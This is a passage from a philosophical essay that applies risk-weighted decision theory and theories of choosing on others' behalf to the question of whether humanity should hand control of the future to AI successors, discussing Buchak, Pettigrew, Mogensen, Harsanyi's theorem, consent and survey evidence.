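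St Jules points out that this kind of caution also discourages people from persuading others to do something safer. Suppose a company is about to hand over control and a critic could talk it out of doing so. Because the handover will happen if the critic does nothing, speaking up would risk losing a very good future and score −101. By this reasoning, a critic who would never hand over control personally should let the company do it.

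The bias remains even when both options offer the same chances of the same results. Suppose each has an even chance of being worth 0 or 1, but one is worth 1 exactly when the other is worth 0. The alternative to the default then has an even chance of making things better or worse by 1, and it scores −1.5. If the alternative is worth 0.1 more in both states, it still scores −1.25, even though it is now at least as likely as the default to reach any level of value and more likely to reach some. St Jules worries that this leads to inaction quite generally, because any act can set off long chains of accidents, some of which will turn out worse than those that would have happened otherwise.

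Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that benevolence is fundamentally a desire for the world to be better, not a desire to make it better oneself. They show that risk aversion about the difference one makes can lead people to choose stochastically dominated options, as in the last example. It can also lead to collective defeat, in which everyone acts on such preferences and the combined result is worse.

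Two countries each considering a limited experiment with AI rule could defeat themselves in this way. Suppose the first country's experiment would add 3 units of value if some theory of consciousness is true and subtract 1 if it is false, while the second country's would subtract 1 if the theory is true and add 3 if it is false. If the theory has an even chance of being true, each country scores its own experiment at −0.5, so both refuse. Had both gone ahead, the world would have gained 2 units whether or not the theory is true.

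St Jules, who has some sympathy for this kind of caution, considers several repairs. One is to score each option relative to the other and compare the results. Handing over then wins, scoring −1 against −101. With this particular function, the comparison always favours the option with the higher expected utility, so the repair removes the caution along with the bias. With other concave functions, it can favour long shots. St Jules gives the example of a choice between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. Both save one life on average, but the repaired rule ranks the gamble higher.

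We could also use a function that levels off for both large losses and large gains, such as the arctangent. Keep then wins whichever option is the default, because a gain of 90 counts for hardly more than a loss of 10 and the loss is more likely. But the choice now depends on the scale, and if we divide every difference by 100 before applying the function, Hand over wins under either default.

Non-consequentialists may give extra weight to the default because they think causing a catastrophe is worse than allowing one. That could be a reason for a company not to start a handover. The implication for humanity as a whole is less clear if control is already passing to AI through many small decisions, because humanity would then be causing the handover by carrying on as usual.

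## Whose attitude to risk should govern a choice made for humanity

People can turn down a good bet with their own savings without justifying it to anyone, but a government or company that decides for everyone whether to hand control to AI must justify its choice, and "I happen to be cautious" is a poor justification. Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) makes the problem worse, because under it people can agree on every value and probability and still rationally disagree about what to do. In the standard example, an expected utility maximiser hands control to AI and a chooser with r(p) = p² keeps it. If both are rational, rationality alone doesn't settle whose attitude should count.

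*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (Thoma 2022) illustrates the question with a patient who has a life-threatening condition. One treatment would shorten the patient's life by two years for certain. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise takes nothing away. Its average loss is only 1.8 years, but a cautious patient might still prefer the certain loss. A doctor choosing for the patient might be free to use any reasonable attitude to risk, be morally required to use a particular one, such as risk neutrality, or have to defer to the patient. Philosophers' intuitions conflict, and ordinary behaviour doesn't help much. Thoma cites a meta-analysis which found that people's choices for others have little to do with what they predict those others would choose.

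### The most cautious attitude within reason

*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) proposes a Risk Principle for choosing on another person's behalf. The chooser should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason.

Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, retells Buchak's example in which you choose how to treat an acquaintance whose injury is either a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would completely relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave the person in mild or moderate pain either way. Buchak thinks you should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

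Buchak's reason is that when we choose for others, we should do what nobody could fault us for. Someone left in intense pain could complain that they would never have taken the risk, while someone left in mild pain can't reasonably complain that we were too careful. Buchak imagines a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without seatbelts, but doesn't need permission to have the belts repaired and arrive late, even if all the passengers would rather have taken the risk. She admits that she can't explain why only complaints about too much risk should count, and relies instead on how people seem to behave.

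Buchak suggests, very tentatively, that a reasonable person could care roughly five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but not much more. That limit would rule out maximin, which ignores the better outcomes altogether.

Buchak doesn't discuss succession, but her limit can be applied to it. The risk function r(p) = p^2.6 gives the worse half of outcomes about five times the weight of the better half. Hand over is worth about 4.4 under this function in the standard example, so the default is to keep control. But someone with this function would hand over if the chance of success were above 0.41 for a prize ten times as good as Keep, or above 0.17 for a prize 100 times as good. If Bentham's Bulldog is right about the size of the prize and the chance of success is 0.3, even the most cautious reasonable person would hand over.

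When both options could turn out terribly, the default can have the stranger effect of ranking an empty future above both. In the two-tailed example where Keep had the larger chance of a terrible future, Keep scores −6.7 with this function, Hand over scores −1.9, and an empty future scores 0.

Buchak later applied the principle to climate policy, where most of the people at risk don't exist yet. In her example, unrestricted industry gives future people a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 and otherwise a benefit of 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of disaster to 1% but gives up the benefit. On average, unrestricted industry is better for them, at −25 against −100. With the risk-avoidant function r(p) = p^2.5, limiting emissions is better, at about −248 against −764. The better policy therefore depends on which attitude to risk we assume future people have, and we can't ask them.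 Buchak concludes that decisions that mainly affect a large group of future people should be very risk-avoidant.

### The climbing party

Pettigrew thinks the Risk Principle is partly right but goes too far. He imagines eight climbers roped together on a snow-covered mountain. The leader comes to a section that is dangerous to climb and nearly impossible to climb back down. If she falls there, she will pull everyone down and they will be badly injured. The weather is changing, so she has to decide before she can consult the others. They all value the summit equally and fear injury equally, but she knows that five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

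A permanent handover is much like this climb, since it would be hard to reverse and everyone would share the result. The climbers at least agreed to rope up, but most of the people a handover would affect have not agreed to anything.

Pettigrew draws a weaker principle from the case than Buchak does. Under her principle, you may not take a risk for an acquaintance if there is even a one-in-a-million chance that they would reject it. Pettigrew would let you consider the evidence about their attitude to risk, giving extra weight to the more cautious possibilities. He also denies that the most cautious member of a group has a veto. Some reasonable people think nuclear power is too dangerous, but he thinks a government may still build nuclear power stations if the great majority disagree.

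Pettigrew's principle also applies only where someone might be harmed. Suppose you are choosing a holiday for yourself and a cautious friend. Budapest is sure to be very good, while Bucharest might be only good or wonderful. He thinks you do nothing wrong by choosing Bucharest, because the worst that can happen is a good holiday.

For groups, he suggests averaging everyone's risk functions:

$$r_G(p) = \lambda_1 r_1(p) + \lambda_2 r_2(p) + \dots + \lambda_n r_n(p)$$

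The weights λ add up to 1 and are larger for more cautious people. Suppose humanity divides like the climbers, with five eighths maximising expected utility and three eighths using r(p) = p³. With equal weights, Hand over scores about 20 in the standard example, twice as much as Keep. For Keep to score higher, each cautious person would need about 4.6 times the weight of each of the others. Pettigrew doesn't say how much extra weight cautious people should get, so his principle doesn't determine which option to choose.

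Because Pettigrew's principle is restricted to harm, it might give cautious people no extra weight in some cases where failed successors leave the future empty. If the successors killed everyone, the harm would be obvious. But suppose they looked after humans until the last of them died peacefully centuries later, and then ran a civilisation that felt nothing. The future would be empty from then on, yet it is hard to name anyone who would have been harmed.

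### Does anyone's attitude deserve deference?

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the climbing case has a simpler explanation. The leader should turn back because she has a duty not to expose people to a significant risk of harm without their consent. Such a duty would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient whose attitude to risk is unknown. Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid the operation, since the patient might well be risk-averse. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh don't claim that the duty is real, only that it fits people's intuitions better.

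If they are right, an opponent of succession should object that people haven't consented to it, and needn't argue about risk functions. Häggström made this objection to Bostrom's model. But nobody can get everyone's consent to a large public project, and human control also exposes people to dangers they never accepted, such as nuclear war. The duty to get consent would need some limit before it could favour either succession or human control.

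They also see no good reason to favour cautious people. A fairer method might be to average all reasonable attitudes, or to rank one option above another only when every reasonable attitude does. Suppose the reasonable attitudes run from expected utility to r(p) = p^2.6. In the standard example, they all favour Keep if the chance of success is below 0.10 and Hand over if it is above 0.41. The 0.3 chance falls between those figures, so the second method ranks neither option above the other.

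Thoma argues that whether we should defer to a person's attitude to risk depends on what such an attitude is. Suppose the doctor gives the cautious patient the risky treatment and the patient loses no years of life. If the patient cared only about years of life, they got everything they wanted, although they would have chosen the safer treatment. If they also minded being exposed to the gamble, they lost something even though it turned out well. Buchak holds that attitudes to risk are only about how to pursue one's goals. On that view, it is hard to see how ignoring a person's attitude makes the result worse for them.

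Respect for autonomy might still require deferring to a person's attitude to risk, but Thoma isn't sure that it does. Someone who always takes the left of two identical lettuces can hardly demand that others do the same when shopping for them. A person's caution is probably more important to who they are than such a habit, but a cautious person might be happy for someone more daring to act for them.

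Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that it is sometimes permissible to choose a riskier option for someone else even if it is worse on average, and that this is easier to justify when all the options are bad. A similar argument might support handing the future to AI if human extinction were nearly certain. *Why I am not a successionist* makes an exception for that situation, though it otherwise opposes a handover.

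### Harsanyi's theorem

Expected utility theorists have an argument for neutrality that starts from individuals' preferences. It uses a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that society's do too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Then society must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities.

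The proof assumes that society is indifferent between options whenever everyone is, so society's score for an option can depend only on how much expected utility the option gives each person. If a fair coin decides between two options, each person's expected utility for the toss is halfway between their expected utilities for the two options, and society's score must be halfway between its two scores. A formula that always takes midpoints to midpoints must be a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, plus a constant.

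So any caution has to come from the individuals' own utilities, and society can't add more. For example, two people can each have 5 for certain, or they can share a coin toss that gives each of them 12 on heads and 0 on tails. Both maximise expected utility, so both prefer the toss, which is worth 6 to each. A planner who applies r(p) = p² to their total welfare values the toss at 0.25 × 24 = 6 and the safe option at 10, and so refuses the toss although both people want it and it affects nobody else. Similarly, if everyone alive would accept an equal share of the standard bet, a p² planner would overrule all of them by keeping control.

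The theorem is less decisive than it looks. Defenders of REU can reject its starting point, because they deny that rational people must satisfy the axioms of expected utility. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities and that the same people exist whatever happens. And if a person's utility rises more slowly than the number of happy years they live, maximising the sum of utilities can still mean being cautious about happy years.

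### When everyone is cautious

Respecting people's preferences is harder if they are risk-avoidant. In Mogensen's simplest case, two people with the risk function r(p) = p² can each have 5 for certain, or a coin toss can give one 11 and the other nothing. Each values the toss at 0.25 × 11 = 2.75, so both prefer the certain 5. But the toss produces a total of 11 however the coin lands, compared with 10 for the safe option. A planner who cares only about total welfare will choose the toss, whatever the planner's own attitude to risk.

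One might blame the conflict on inequality, since the toss leaves someone with nothing. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a version that avoids this problem:

| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | Ann small, Bob large | Ann small, Bob nothing | Ann small, Bob nothing |
| Second policy | Ann large, Bob small | Ann nothing, Bob small | Ann small, Bob nothing |

"Small" and "large" describe the benefits that Ann and Bob receive. In every column, the policies produce the same benefits and differ only in who gets which, so an impartial planner should find them equally good. Yet if Ann and Bob both have the Allais preferences, both prefer the first policy, because it guarantees Ann a benefit and gives Bob a 1% chance of a large benefit instead of a 2% chance of a small one. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh prefer to resolve this conflict by denying that people's preferences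 about risk reflect what is in their best interest.

Pettigrew accepts that a planner will sometimes override what everyone prefers. In *Utilitarianism and risk* (Pettigrew 2023), he argues that the planner primarily has to justify to people the choice of risk function, rather than the decision itself. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes but doesn't specify how to pursue them under uncertainty, so the planner also needs an attitude to risk and can reasonably take it from the people affected. If they complain that everyone preferred the other option, the planner can answer that each of them was considering their own welfare, while the planner was considering the total.

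The published version of *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) replies with a case like Ann and Bob's. The total is the same under both policies, so every risk function permits either. A planner who picks the policy both people dislike therefore can't defend the choice by saying that the calculation used those people's own attitude to risk. Mogensen thinks that anyone who finds respect for others' attitudes compelling will also find this choice disrespectful. On this view, the planner should use each person's own attitude to work out what each gamble is worth to that person, and then combine the results.

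### People who might never exist

But Mogensen also argues that this method fails when a choice affects who will exist. To work out what a gamble is worth to someone, we need to know how well off they would be in each outcome. A person who never exists has no level of welfare, so we can't do the calculation.

Succession has this problem in an extreme form. If all the value of a successful handover lies in the lives of conscious successors, we can't ask whether the gamble is too risky for them, because they exist only if it succeeds. Some philosophers would give people who never exist a welfare of zero, which Mogensen finds as incredible as giving logic a temperature. Assigning zero would also give even the most timid successors no reason to object to the standard bet, since Keep would leave each of them with zero for certain.

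Mogensen considers another repair, which asks what a gamble is worth to the members of each population that might exist and then applies REU to the possible populations. He tests it on the following gamble, in which the states are equally likely and everyone uses r(p) = p²:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | does not exist | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | does not exist |

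This gamble scores 6.67. If Csaba also exists in State 3, with a life worth 1, the score falls to 4.56 even though nobody is worse off. States 2 and 3 then contain the same three people, so the rule treats the difference between those states as a risk to each of them, and their risk aversion lowers the total.

The veil of ignorance might offer a way to decide whose attitude to risk should govern, since nobody behind it knows who they will be. Buchak applies the most risk-avoidant reasonable attitude behind the veil and concludes that the interests of the worse off should get extra weight. According to Nebel's *Rank-weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance*, her approach leads to some choices that violate unanimous preferences and others that guarantee worse distributions. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects her assumption, adapted from Harsanyi,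 that people behind the veil should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. This assumption would be especially awkward for a decision about handing the future to AI, because we would first have to decide whether "anyone" includes successors who exist only after the handover.

Mogensen is willing to count only the risk attitudes of people who are certain to exist, and to treat effects on everyone else as a separate, impersonal part of morality. The attitudes of people alive today would then count in decisions about risks to their own lives. But respect for others' attitudes would not determine how cautious to be about the next billion years, which contain most of what is at stake in handing the future to AI.

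### Successors with made-to-order attitudes

A choice can also determine what attitudes to risk future people have. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone who could have a child in their turbulent twenties or a different child in their stable thirties. The earlier child would be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The later child would be sure of a satisfactory life but would grow up loving risk. Whichever child the parent has, the choice was wrong by that child's attitude to risk, because the cautious child's attitude favours the sure satisfactory life and the risk-loving child's favours the gamble.

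Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object to the natural solution of judging each option only by the attitudes of the people who would exist under it. They imagine a parent choosing between a quiet suburb and a hectic city. In both places the child is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, but each outcome is slightly better in the suburb. The child would grow up cautious in the suburb and bold in the city. A bold person values the same gamble more highly than a cautious person does, so this solution favours the city, even though the child's life would be slightly worse there.

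AI developers could exploit this far more easily than parents could, because they might be able to set their successors' attitudes directly. Suppose two designs each have a 0.3 chance of making a good future and otherwise leave it empty. The timid design's good future is worth 105, and its members use r(p) = p². The bold design's good future is worth 100, and its members use r(p) = √p, which gives good outcomes extra weight. If we judge each handover by its successors' own attitude, the timid design scores about 9.5 and the bold one about 55. Keep still scores 10, so by this standard we should reject the better design and hand over to the worse one.

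A developer who wanted permission for a handover could therefore get it by building successors that like taking risks. The obvious way to prevent this is to consider only attitudes to risk that don't depend on the choice, such as those of people alive now.

### What the public would accept

Surveys provide some evidence about those attitudes. In the Blue Rose Research poll that Teslo reported, a majority of American adults wanted humans to make all major decisions, and a smaller majority rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. This is good evidence that most Americans would not consent to succession today. But it doesn't measure their attitude to risk, because respondents said which future they wanted, not whether they would take a bet with known odds. Someone could reject AI rule because they are cautious, distrust the odds, or would dislike AI rule even if it went well.

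A better survey would describe each future, vary the chance of success and find the chance at which people switch. An expected-utility maximiser who accepts the standard example's values would switch at 0.10, and the most cautious person Buchak considers reasonable would switch at about 0.41. The survey should also give people the option of dividing the future, to distinguish risk avoidance from square-root value. A similar survey could test Häggström's guess that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for the chance of a much longer life.

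Pettigrew cites experiments suggesting that most people are fairly risk-averse, and he expects this to remain true. Buchak doubts that we can know so much about people who are distant from us. She points out that a small group can decide for a larger one if the larger group has authorised it, or if the small group is representative in the relevant ways. Future generations haven't authorised anyone, and we have little reason to think they will share our attitudes to risk. A poll of American adults isn't even a representative sample of people alive today.

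Present attitudes could still affect the result. Buchak argues that when future people are at least as numerous as present people and have more at stake, the group's choice can be no riskier than one that gives the two groups equal weight. Suppose we assign future people r(p) = p^2.6 and average the two groups' risk functions, as Pettigrew suggests. In the standard example, Hand over scores about 17 and beats Keep if present people maximise expected utility, but scores about 6.7 and loses if they use r(p) = p².

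A vote to hand the future to AI permanently would need more authority than a vote to refuse for now, because the handover would leave later generations no say. A majority today has no better claim to impose a ban that later generations could never lift, because that would take away their choice too.
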